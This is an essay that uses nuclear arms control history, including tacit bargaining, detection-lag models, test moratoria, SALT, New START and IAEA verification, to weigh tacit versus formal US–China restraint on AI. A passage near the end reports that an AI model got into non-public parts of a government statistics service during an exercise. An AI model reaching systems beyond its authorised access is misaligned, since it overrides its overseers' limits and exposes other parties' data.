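# Nuclear arms control history as a guide to tacit versus formal AI deterrence

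## How restraint works with and without a treaty

Arms control is cooperation between rival states to limit weapons. *Arms Control and Arms Race*, an encyclopedia entry, describes limits that rest on "tacit or explicit agreement". Either the United States or China could make a bid for AI dominance, and either may hold back because it fears how the other would respond. The two countries can leave this restraint unwritten or put it in agreements that each side can check. Much of the argument over which is better draws on the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union used both kinds of restraint.

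Tacit restraint means that each side holds back because it expects the other to, with no agreed text. A formal agreement is a written commitment between states. It need not be legally binding or provide for verification, the process of judging from evidence whether a party is keeping an agreement. New START, the 2010 US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, was a formal agreement with inspections. A confidence-building measure lowers the risk of misreading without limiting capabilities. Examples include hotlines and rules of conduct like those in the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the US and Soviet navies. These arrangements existed alongside mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after the other has struck first. MAD does not require an agreement, and neither does its proposed AI counterpart, Mutual Assured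 AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals deter a bid for dominance by threatening to disable the project.

### Limits that nobody negotiates

The standard account of how enemies keep to a limit they never discussed comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) studied what he called tacit bargaining, in which communication is incomplete or impossible. The parties may be unable to talk, unwilling to talk, or unwilling to trust any agreement they reached.

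Schelling began with a puzzle without conflict. Two parachutists land in unfamiliar territory with identical maps and no radios, and have to find each other. Each must guess where the other will go, knowing that the other is guessing too. When Schelling tried one version of the map on eight people, seven chose the bridge. He called such a place a focal point, meaning an outcome conspicuous enough that each side expects the other to expect it.

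People can often coordinate without talking even when their interests conflict. In a second puzzle, two commanders each want as much territory as possible but also want to avoid a clash, and they must choose their lines without communicating. Of the 22 people who played one of the commanders, 14 drew the line exactly along the river. Schelling summed up the argument for such a line as "If not here, where?" The river may well favour one side, but the other side accepts it because there is no other line that both would expect.

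A third puzzle bears more directly on arms control. Two people with incomes of $100 and $150 must split a $25 tax without conferring. Most respondents chose $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When Schelling added facts about family size and spending habits, most chose an even split instead. The added facts were all arguably relevant, but they made the income ratio stand out less. These were informal trials on a few dozen people, so they show that such coordination can happen but provide little evidence of how often governments manage it.

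Schelling concluded from this that tacit limits have to differ from the alternatives in kind, because differences of degree give neither side a place to stop. His main case was poison gas, which the main powers fighting in Europe in the Second World War refrained from using against each other's armies. A rule of "no gas" was clear without discussion, while "some gas" would have raised questions of how much, where and against whom. Other rules might have been fairer, but neither side could have guessed which one the other had in mind, and a failed first attempt might have ended the chance of any limit. He similarly argued that both sides in the Korean War could recognise a line between atomic weapons and everything else, whereas a limit on the size of atomic weapons or the choice of targets would have been much harder to hold. A numerical ceiling on the computing power used to train an AI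 model is a poor candidate for tacit agreement by this test, since a slightly higher ceiling would look just as reasonable.

The restraint on gas was not purely tacit, since the European belligerents had all signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed chemical weapons in war. In a later passage, reproduced in Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, Schelling argued that the protocol did not itself explain the restraint. In his view, it gave both sides a rule they could keep if they chose, and the threat of retaliation in kind enforced it. If he is right, tacit and formal restraint can be combined in one arrangement, with a written text setting the rule and a tacit threat enforcing it.

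Schelling soon applied the idea to peacetime. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, a 1960 essay later reprinted in *Daedalus*, Schelling (2005) found a good deal of arms control without treaties. The superpowers kept their bomber patrols behind recognisable lines and did not jam each other's military communications. They had also stopped testing nuclear weapons, without a signed document or right of inspection, apparently because each expected the other to resume if it did. He thought a complete halt more durable than a selective one, for the same reason that "no gas" is a more durable limit than "some gas". But he called such limits "uncertain and insecure" because nobody had even nominally promised to honour them, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

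The same essay compares what each method requires. Negotiators can agree on clear wording without knowing each other's motives. In a tacit arrangement, each side has to make its motive understood, or the other cannot tell what would count as reciprocating. Suppose the United States bought more missile submarines because they can survive an attack and so need not fire early. It might intend this as an invitation for Moscow to build forces that can also wait, but Moscow might see only an increase in missiles.

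A different problem with detailed agreements is that they become outdated. Schelling's example was a warning satellite that seems reassuring one year and turns out the next to be an aid to targeting. During the test-ban talks, someone discovered between two conferences that a state might muffle an underground explosion, which made a ban look harder to police than it had a year before. Schelling expected similar surprises in every negotiation, and the problem is worse when the technology changes quickly.

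Even so, Schelling did not oppose treaties. He and Morton Halperin wrote *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), a primer. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control*, its purpose was stabilisation and reassurance. On this view, the number of weapons matters less than whether they give anyone an incentive to strike first, so an agreement can succeed even if it leaves both sides with more weapons, as long as they are safer.

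Michael Krepon's *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (Arms Control Wonk, 2013) revisits Thomas Schelling's mid-1980s *Foreign Affairs* essay of the same name. Schelling admired the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences and so left each side open to retaliation. He judged the talks on offensive weapons since then "mostly mindless, without a guiding philosophy", because negotiators had turned from the character of weapons to their numbers. Both sides ended up matching each other's arsenals for the sake of matching them.

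Kenneth Adelman was similarly pessimistic. In *Arms Control With and Without Agreements*, he wrote that conservatives and liberals agreed that negotiation had achieved little, since it had stopped neither the Soviet build-up that worried conservatives nor the arms race that worried liberals. But soon afterwards, in 1987, Washington and Moscow agreed to eliminate their intermediate- and shorter-range missiles, which, as Krepon notes, surprised almost everybody. The historian James Cameron also finds Schelling's focus on stability between the superpowers too narrow, because American policymakers were balancing the interest they shared with Moscow against their promise to defend allies.

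### When rivals misread each other

Disappointment with treaties revived interest in restraint by example. In 1985 the physicist Richard Garwin proposed that the United States put half its strategic forces temporarily out of action by sending submarines to the Antarctic, piling 20 metres of earth over missile silos and mothballing bombers. The United States would then give the Soviet Union six weeks to do the same. George Downs and David Rocke studied when such a gesture would be worthwhile.

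In *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, Downs and Rocke (1987) define tacit bargaining as trying to change a rival's policy through one's own behaviour, when the desired result requires the rival's voluntary cooperation. They simulated an arms race in which both states are already building at the rate that suits them best, and one then makes a cooperative gesture. The rival may match the gesture, respond cautiously with a smaller one, or keep building regardless. A rival that prefers an arms race to mutual restraint will keep building whatever gesture the first state makes. The first state does not know which kind of rival it faces, so the value of its gesture depends on how likely it thinks each kind is.

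Tacit bargaining is harder when each side misreads the other's motives. Downs and Rocke drew on psychological research into such misjudgments and built a bias into the simulation. They remark in a note that a larger bias makes tacit bargaining "almost impossible", and that a smaller one "would be historically naive". So on their own estimate, real arms races are close to the point where tacit cooperation fails. That is a serious problem for Schelling's account, because two sides can recognize the same focal point and still not know whether the other has crossed the line.

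Negotiation has some of the same problems. Two years earlier, Downs, Rocke and Siverson's *Arms Races and Cooperation* had compared unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation when states face deliberate misrepresentation, poor intelligence, faulty interpretation and weak control over their own side. More recently, *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) separates the information problems more sharply: doubt about what a rival wants or can do, imperfect observation of what it is doing, and uncertainty about what it believes about oneself. A written text helps most with a related problem, uncertainty about what both sides take the rule to be. It does much less about imperfect observation unless it comes with some means of monitoring.

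### How long cheating can stay hidden

An example with invented numbers shows why the way states monitor each other matters. Suppose each state earns 3 per period while both hold back. A state that cheats earns 5 per period until the other finds out, after which both race and each earns 1 per period. Each state values a payoff one period away at 0.9 of the same payoff today.

Holding back forever is then worth 3 + 3 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.9² + … = 30. The detection lag, L, is the number of periods between the start of cheating and its discovery. Cheating brings 5 per period for L periods and 1 per period after that, which is worth 50 − 40 × 0.9^L in total.

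| Detection lag (periods) | Value of cheating | Value of restraint | Does restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0 | 30 | Yes |
| 3 | 20.8 | 30 | Yes |
| 6 | 28.7 | 30 | Yes |
| 7 | 30.9 | 30 | No |
| 12 | 38.7 | 30 | No |

Restraint holds with a detection lag of six periods but fails with a lag of seven. Signing a treaty does not in itself change this result. A treaty helps only if it changes one of the inputs to the calculation, most obviously by giving each side access that shortens the lag.

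The example so far assumes that the injured side can always catch up once it learns the truth. That assumption fails with breakout, which means leaving or cheating on an arrangement and gaining a decisive advantage before others can respond. Suppose that T periods of undetected cheating win a permanent lead. The cheat collects 5 per period for T periods and 8 per period ever after, which is worth 50 + 30 × 0.9^T. That is more than 50 for any T, while restraint is worth only 30, so cheating has to be discovered before T periods have passed. If breakout takes four periods, the six-period detection lag that was short enough in the earlier example is too long.

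Governments can also be slow to respond to violations they have detected. The National Institute for Public Policy, or NIPP (2026), a US think tank, charges that Washington is typically reluctant to call out or act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process, and that it keeps honouring agreements after its opponents have stopped. In the example, if intelligence agencies find a violation in period three and politicians respond in period seven, the lag is seven. Tacit arrangements may have an advantage here, since there is no process to protect. But they also lack an agreed definition of a violation, which gives a reluctant government another excuse to wait.

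### Why states do not simply inspect everything

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, fault studies including Downs and Rocke's later work for taking imperfect monitoring as given. A state can make its arming as visible as it likes by opening its territory to inspectors, so if secrecy is the obstacle, the question is why states so seldom do so.

Coe and Vaynman argue that inspection can prevent an arms control deal by revealing too much. A visit that confirms a base holds no banned weapons also shows the inspecting side how to attack the base. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. When no level of access meets both requirements, the states make no deal, even though both would be better off with one.

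For an agreement that relies only on what a state can see for itself, with no help from the other side, their condition is

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

The right side is the temptation to cheat, where λ is the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds, W − V is what success would gain over being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to forfeit, where S is the surplus the deal creates and τ is the chance of spotting an attempt that has not yet succeeded. δ discounts the future, as 0.9 did above. Fast or decisive arming raises the temptation and so calls for better monitoring. Capabilities that closely resemble civilian ones also call for better monitoring, because they lower τ. Coe and Vaynman contrast warships, which are big and look like nothing else, with cyber weapons. Mauricio Baker's study of nuclear verification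 considers where AI chips and data centres fall on that scale.

The condition also weakens Schelling's case for preferring "none" to "some". A limit of zero is the easiest to recognise, but cheating on it also brings the largest gain, since a few hidden weapons matter far more against a rival with none than against a rival with a hundred. Coe and Vaynman conclude that a ban needs closer monitoring than a cap. The limits best suited to tacit agreement may therefore be the ones that most need inspectors.

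Between the world wars, the great powers were able to limit large warships without inspections because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it on the slipway. They reached no agreement on aircraft because factories making civilian planes could switch to bombers. Inspectors might have policed one, but Britain refused to admit them for fear of exposing how poorly armed it was, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

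Iraq in the 1990s illustrates the trade-off between transparency and security. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, chiefly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that both hid weapons work and guarded his life. He had reason to fear inspections, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials wrongly took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and this mistake contributed to a war.

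The trade-off between verification and secrecy can ease. Reconnaissance satellites made the first strategic arms limits of 1972 possible without inspectors. They are an example of national technical means, a state's own remote sensors for watching another's compliance. For the 1987 missile treaty, American officials first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The two governments settled for narrower access, including a sensor at a factory gate that could identify a banned missile without exposing the design of a permitted one. Coe and Vaynman attribute the agreement to both sides coming to see the trade-off as mild. That may be right, but Mikhail Gorbachev had also taken power in the meantime, and it is hard to separate the effect of better inspection design from that of a Soviet leadership that had stopped believing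 its own generals about the need for secrecy.

In the model, if monitoring were perfect and revealed only whether a side was arming, a deal would be possible no matter how quickly one side could arm or how slowly the other would react. The slow side would be no worse off than without a deal, because it would see the arming at once and respond at the same speed as before. NIPP's complaint about Washington implies that having an agreement can make a government slower to react. If so, the deal itself creates a danger that the model leaves out.

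Results like these depend on the assumed payoffs. In the worked example, raising the reward for undetected cheating from 5 to 7 cuts the longest tolerable detection lag from six periods to three. Making governments less patient, with a discount factor of 0.8, has the same effect even if the rewards stay unchanged. Coe and Vaynman assume that monitoring never raises a false alarm, but they acknowledge that frequent false alarms would make deals harder to sustain. This matters for any technology whose civilian and military uses look alike. They also assume that both sides know the odds and the stakes. Nobody knows what a lasting lead in AI would be worth, or whether one is possible, and Washington and Beijing could value it very differently. Calculations like these can show which quantities matter, above all the detection lag and the time to breakout, but the values have to come from the record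 of actual arrangements and from the technology itself.

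## What Cold War arrangements achieved, and what the US and China have copied

### The test moratorium, 1958–61

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 without signing an agreement. The Soviet Union had announced a halt in March but resumed testing in the autumn because the Americans and British had carried on. President Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban were due to open in Geneva, if the Soviet Union stopped too. The Soviet Union tested two more bombs in the first days of November. Eisenhower declared that this released the United States from its promise, but he continued the suspension.

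Each side monitored the other's nuclear tests with seismometers and with aircraft that collected radioactive debris. These methods reliably detected large explosions in the air but could miss small ones underground. By 1961 the Western governments wanted at least a dozen on-site inspections a year to cover that gap, and the Soviet Union was offering three.

The parties also never agreed on what counted as a test. From January 1960, scientists at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, secretly ran a few dozen experiments in which the nuclear reaction released less energy than a pound of high explosive. Eisenhower approved them on the grounds that they were not weapons tests, but nobody asked the Soviet government whether it agreed.

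The Soviet Union ended the moratorium openly, not by cheating. In July 1961, as the Berlin crisis grew, Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that they would resume testing, over the objections of the physicist Andrei Sakharov. The government announced the decision at the end of August and exploded the first bomb on 1 September. More than 50 tests followed in about two months, including the largest explosion ever set off.

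American monitors detected the explosions almost immediately, but they had missed the preparations. The United States conducted a small underground test within two weeks but needed almost eight months to resume testing in the atmosphere. President John Kennedy concluded that Washington ought "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". Still, the Soviet head start fell well short of breakout, since no series of tests could have disarmed the United States. In 1963 the three governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could monitor the others from outside their territory, but still allowed underground tests.

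### SALT I, 1972

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the first strategic arms limits in Moscow on 26 May 1972. They signed a treaty on missile defences and a five-year Interim Agreement that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. The United States had 1,054 launchers on land and the Soviet Union about 1,600. Separate ceilings covered missile tubes on submarines.

The available means of verification largely determined what the agreement limited. The Soviet Union would not admit inspectors, so the negotiators limited silos and submarines, which satellites could count. Satellites could not see how many warheads a missile carried, and the agreement did not limit warheads. Both sides fitted several to each missile and added thousands to their arsenals over the decade while keeping to the freeze.

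The written text did make satellites more useful. Each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide launchers, and a joint commission handled queries in private. In 1976 Soviet delegates admitted to the commission that their side was late in dismantling 41 old launchers, and the two sides agreed on a new deadline.

In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, where the missile defence treaty did not allow one. National technical means had detected the violation, but they could not force Moscow to admit it, which it did only in 1989.

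When the Interim Agreement expired in October 1977, each government announced that it would keep to the limits while they negotiated a replacement. They signed the replacement, SALT II, in 1979. The US Senate never approved it, but both sides broadly observed its ceilings until the United States deliberately exceeded one in November 1986. Washington and Moscow thus held to numerical limits for nine years with no treaty in force. Neither side could have guessed a figure like 1,054 without talking, but once negotiators had written the figures down, they became focal points that outlasted the legal obligation. This qualifies Schelling's argument that numbers make poor tacit limits. A negotiated ceiling on AI computing power might likewise survive the lapse of its treaty.

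### The Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972

American and Soviet warships spent much of the 1960s harassing each other by cutting across bows and pointing guns, while aircraft flew low over ships. In May 1967 an American destroyer, the USS *Walker*, collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. Either navy could have mistaken an accident for the start of an attack.

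The agreement that the two navies' chiefs signed on 25 May 1972 required captains to stay clear of the other side's formations and to keep surveillance ships far enough away not to get in the way. It banned mock attacks and shining searchlights at a ship's bridge, and set out signals for captains to announce what they were about to do. Both sides also promised a few days' warning of exercises that might endanger shipping. The agreement did not limit the size, armament or location of either fleet. Naval officers from both sides met every year to go through complaints, largely out of public view.

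Checking compliance required no inspectors, because any captain whose ship was the target of a mock attack saw the violation as it happened. He could report it, and his navy could raise it through the naval attaché or at the next review. Few other subjects of arms control have this large advantage.

*A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (Lynn-Jones, 1985) reports that serious incidents between the US and Soviet navies fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 by the early 1980s, following the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. The size of the fall is uncertain because the figures rest largely on what the US Navy chose to record as serious. But the Soviet fleet had grown and the two navies were meeting more often, so the fall can't be put down to fewer encounters. The agreement's annual reviews also continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when Washington cut many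 other contacts.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement is still in force between the United States and Russia. Its limits showed in February 1988, when Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in waters off Crimea that Moscow claimed as its own. The two sides disagreed about whether the American ships had a right to be there, and rules on how ships manoeuvre could not settle that.

China and the United States have a long-running dispute over American surveillance off the Chinese coast. Their 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement copied the annual meeting from the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, but not its rules for ships and aircraft. China objects to the surveillance patrols, and rules that made them safer might also have made them look legitimate. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, China held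 the American crew for 11 days, and for hours no senior Chinese official would take the US ambassador's call.

The US and Chinese militaries added non-binding rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014 and 2015, but the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky intercepts by Chinese aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. China also suspended the annual meetings in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and did not resume them until 2024. Beijing uses the talks as something to withhold, unlike Moscow, which generally treated its naval talks as too useful to break off.

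### New START, 2010–26

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The United States and Russia both met these limits by the February 2018 deadline. They exchanged data on their forces twice a year and notified each other whenever a missile or bomber moved or changed status.

The inspections covered what satellites could not verify under SALT I. Each side could conduct 18 a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the inspectors picked a missile, the hosts opened its front section, and the inspectors counted the covered objects inside without seeing their design. The two countries carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

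Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never restarted. Russia refused to resume them in August 2022, and in February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended the treaty but promised to stay within its limits. He complained that the West wanted to inspect Russian nuclear bases while it was helping Ukraine to attack them, and Ukrainian drones had hit a bomber base two months earlier. His complaint fits Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security well, though he also had an obvious interest in punishing Washington for arming Ukraine.

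The United States quickly became less confident about Russia's warhead numbers once it lost the inspections and data. In its report on 2024, the State Department judged that Russia had not gone far over the warhead limit but might have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year.

The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Putin had offered to keep to the ceilings for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump did not take up the offer when the treaty lapsed, and Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then said that Moscow would stay within the limits for as long as Washington did. It is impossible to confirm from public information whether either has done so. Satellites can still count silos and submarines, but both countries have missiles that could carry more warheads than they do now, and neither country is opening them for inspectors.

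Trump wants "a new, improved and modernized" deal that includes China, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Beijing has little reason to accept limits while it holds some 600 warheads and the United States and Russia each hold more than 5,000. When the three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised to talk about nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the declaration would not force anyone to comply.

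### How much four cases can prove

None of these arrangements ended because of hidden cheating. Khrushchev announced that he would resume nuclear tests, SALT I expired on schedule, and Putin suspended New START in a televised speech. The detection lag may matter less than bargaining models imply, because governments leave openly when politics changes. Alternatively, monitoring may have deterred cheating that would otherwise have happened. These cases can't distinguish between the two explanations, because they don't show what the same governments would have done with worse monitoring.

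Four cases are also very few, and governments did not sign these agreements at random moments. Nixon and Brezhnev's governments concluded the naval agreement and SALT I on consecutive days at the same summit, during a thaw both leaders wanted. New START came out of Barack Obama's attempt to repair relations with Moscow. A government willing to sign is probably already inclined to behave, so some of the good conduct that followed would have happened without the agreements. The naval agreement is the best evidence that the thaw does not explain everything, because incidents were still well below their pre-agreement level in the early 1980s, when relations were about as bad as they had been for twenty years.

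The historical record also underrepresents tacit restraint, because a government's quiet decision not to build a weapon leaves much less evidence than a treaty does. The 1958 moratorium is well known partly because the three governments announced it and its end was so conspicuous. Historians may never have identified some successful cases of tacit restraint.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

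Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Official talks on AI itself had already lapsed after a single session in May 2024. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without another. Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026.

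*China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, the first session of the new dialogue was part of the September round of economic talks, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led for the United States. The Incidents at Sea reviews, by contrast, brought together officers who commanded the ships involved.

Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. The White House then announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) also quotes the Chinese State Council's version, which is almost identical but refers throughout to "AI". The White House said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super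 intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The difference may be cosmetic, but the two texts use different names for the technology whose incidents they cover. The governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

The US–Soviet agreement of September 1971 on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war is a closer precedent than the Cold War hotline that commentators cited. It required each side to notify the other after an unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation, when warning systems detected unidentified objects, and before certain missile launches.

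Neither government has published anything so specific for AI. Two days before the November summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel, what they would have to report or what should happen after an alert. OpenAI had disclosed that one of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal exercise in June, and it is unclear whether Washington would have to warn Beijing about a similar incident.

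| | Incidents at Sea (1972) | US–China maritime agreement (1998) | AI dialogue and channel (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of conduct | Manoeuvres, signals, no mock attacks | None; separate non-binding rules from 2014 | None published |
| Who notices a breach or incident | The other ship's crew | The other ship's or aircraft's crew | Often only the developer |
| Regular meetings | Annual, between navies | Annual, but China has suspended them | Dialogue, with one session in September 2026 |
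| Limits on capabilities | None | None | None |

The second row shows the main weakness in the comparison with ships. A company that loses control of a model may be the only party that knows, so the channel works only if a government learns of the failure and chooses to tell a rival. Such a report could expose a weakness in a leading American or Chinese system. The rival would also have to believe it.

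Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that the dialogue and channel are confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they would not slow either country's AI development or change the balance between them, and they lack verification and enforcement. She is right that the published terms restrain neither side.

Whether the AI channel counts as arms control depends on the definition, though. Lynn-Jones counted the 1972 naval agreement as arms control even though it limited no ships. Schelling and Halperin would have counted it too, since they used the term for any military cooperation between enemies that makes war less likely. Under that older definition, the AI channel could also qualify if it made war less likely. Unlike the naval agreement, however, the AI dialogue so far has no rules for the two sides to review.

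*AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, suggested an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the naval one and aimed chiefly at uncrewed ships and aircraft. One purpose was to reduce doubt about intent. If a drone boat swerves at a destroyer, the captain cannot tell whether an officer ordered it, the software was written to do it or the software failed. *U.S. and China Can Show World Leadership by Safeguarding Military AI* (2023), from the same think tank, the Center for a New American Security, called for shared measures in place of unilateral statements. The US and China have since adopted something close to another suggestion in the 2021 paper, human control over nuclear launch, but they have no incidents agreement for autonomous systems.

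Bessent raised expectations before the Shenzhen summit when he said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). But in September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

The official Chinese account of the presidents' meeting on 19 November, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for more communication on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Neither this account nor Bessent's the next day mentions a session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place.

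Bessent claimed a broader agreement. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Xi's sentence in the Chinese account is compatible with this but much vaguer, and it does not mention military operations. If Bessent's version is accurate, the presidents have made an oral pledge, and neither can observe whether the other keeps it. American aircraft could collect debris from a Soviet nuclear test in 1961, but the use of a weapon leaves no comparable trace of whether a person approved it.

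## Can nuclear verification be applied to AI?

US and Chinese pledges on AI include no means of checking them. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) studies whether such pledges could be verified by looking at three types of nuclear agreement: nonproliferation treaties, in which states without nuclear weapons promised never to build them; US–Soviet and US–Russian arms limits; and bans on nuclear testing. For each type, Baker examined how verification worked, what it caught and missed, and what worried governments during negotiations.

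For AI, Baker considered only the training of models on thousands of specialised chips. Inspectors can count chips, although the count does not measure what a model can do. Algorithms and data are much harder to track. States might, for example, want to verify a rule that halts the training of a large model once its skill at cyberattacks reaches a set level. The chips would help to check compliance, for instance by keeping a log of their activity that nobody could alter undetected.

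Baker asked whether states could verify an AI treaty. He set aside whether they should want one and did not compare a treaty with tacit restraint.

### What inspectors caught and missed

Baker's main finding is that the strongest widely used verification system of each type has had no known major failure. For test bans, this is a global network of about 300 sensor stations, which detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. For American and Russian weapons, it is the data exchanges and inspections in treaties such as New START. For nonproliferation, it is the fullest version of the safeguards run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog.

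The IAEA's inspectors work mainly from accounts in which each state reports its nuclear facilities and the material they hold. Inspectors count and weigh containers, take samples, and fit seals and cameras so that they don't have to remeasure everything on the next visit. They visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon, because the agency is trying to keep its detection lag shorter than the time to breakout. Critics argue that these intervals are now too long because modern enrichment is so fast.

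Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under these safeguards. States that wanted a bomb bypassed them. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited and nearly succeeded. Outsiders discovered it only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities that the safeguards did not detect.

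The inspectors' job was to check declared sites, the facilities a state had reported under an agreement. They had very little power to search for undeclared sites, which a state had hidden or left out. According to the experts Baker cites, the original negotiators assumed that intelligence agencies would spot secret plants, that most states could not build a full set of nuclear facilities on their own, and that governments would refuse anything more intrusive.

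After Iraq, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that lets inspectors visit almost any location, usually at 24 hours' notice, and test surfaces for traces of nuclear material. More than half of the states without nuclear weapons have adopted it. Its record is clean so far, but this is weak evidence that it works, because Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme with the protocol in force. The states that accept such inspections are also likely to be the ones with least to hide. And the agency still relies on others to tell it where to look. Baker counts four states where it investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities. In three, it acted mainly on tips from intelligence agencies, and the fourth was Iraq after its defeat.

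The US–Russian record also has flaws. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, unlike the four arrangements in the previous section, collapsed over alleged secret cheating. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, about five years after Russia had begun developing it, and later withdrew from the treaty. Baker tentatively judges American monitoring adequate, partly because Russia had still deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles several years after the accusation. A five-year lag was tolerable for one class of missile, but verification that slow would be useless for AI if a lead of a year or two proved decisive.

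### Secrecy, cost and precedent

AI companies and governments would fear that inspectors might steal or sabotage their models. Baker points out that governments accepted similar risks with nuclear technology. Nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy plants, and the superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. States also let inspectors and cameras near centrifuges whose designs were secret.

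The comparison works well for locating a data centre but less well for checking what happens inside it. A New START inspector needed only to count the covered objects on a missile. Checking how a company trained a model may require some access to its code, its data or the model itself, and Baker concedes that nuclear arms control has no obvious counterpart to this. The trade-off between transparency and security is also sharper, because an inspector who copied a model would gain the capability itself. Baker's optimism therefore depends on engineers first developing ways to check chips that protect private data and create no serious security holes, at an acceptable cost.

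In an appendix, Baker judges the cost of AI inspections by comparing them with the IAEA inspections that states already accept. The agency carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. Estimates at the time put the number of large data centres worldwide at 100 to 1,000, and only some of them held advanced AI chips.

Baker also estimates the output lost to interruptions. Sales of nuclear energy make up about 0.4% of world output. If each plant loses two days a year to inspections, the loss is 0.4% × 2/365, or about 0.002% of world output. For AI, he supposes that a serious violation would take 10,000 chips, that inspectors want a 90% chance of catching it, and that examining one chip puts 100 out of use for a day. Inspectors would then need to examine about 0.023% of all the chips each year. To avoid understating the loss, he assumes that AI chips produce all of world output.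 The loss would then be 0.023% × 100/365, or about 0.006% of world output, roughly three times the nuclear figure.

Baker calls these approximations extremely rough, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that a serious violation takes 10,000 chips. If better algorithms made one possible with 1,000, inspectors would have to examine ten times as many chips and the loss would rise to about 0.06%. The calculation also leaves out the hardware, which could cost far more than the inspections. Baker, Kulp and colleagues calculate in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that if the security features on four million advanced chips proved inadequate, replacing the chips would cost $120 billion. The IAEA's verification budget for 2022 was about $150 million.

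The remaining obstacle is that no government has the legal authority to inspect a rival's data centres, or any experience of doing so. Nuclear inspectors also started without authority or experience and gained them in stages. The IAEA's early safeguards covered only research reactors, then expanded to all declared facilities and, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, to undeclared ones. Washington and Moscow tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles before applying them to long-range ones.

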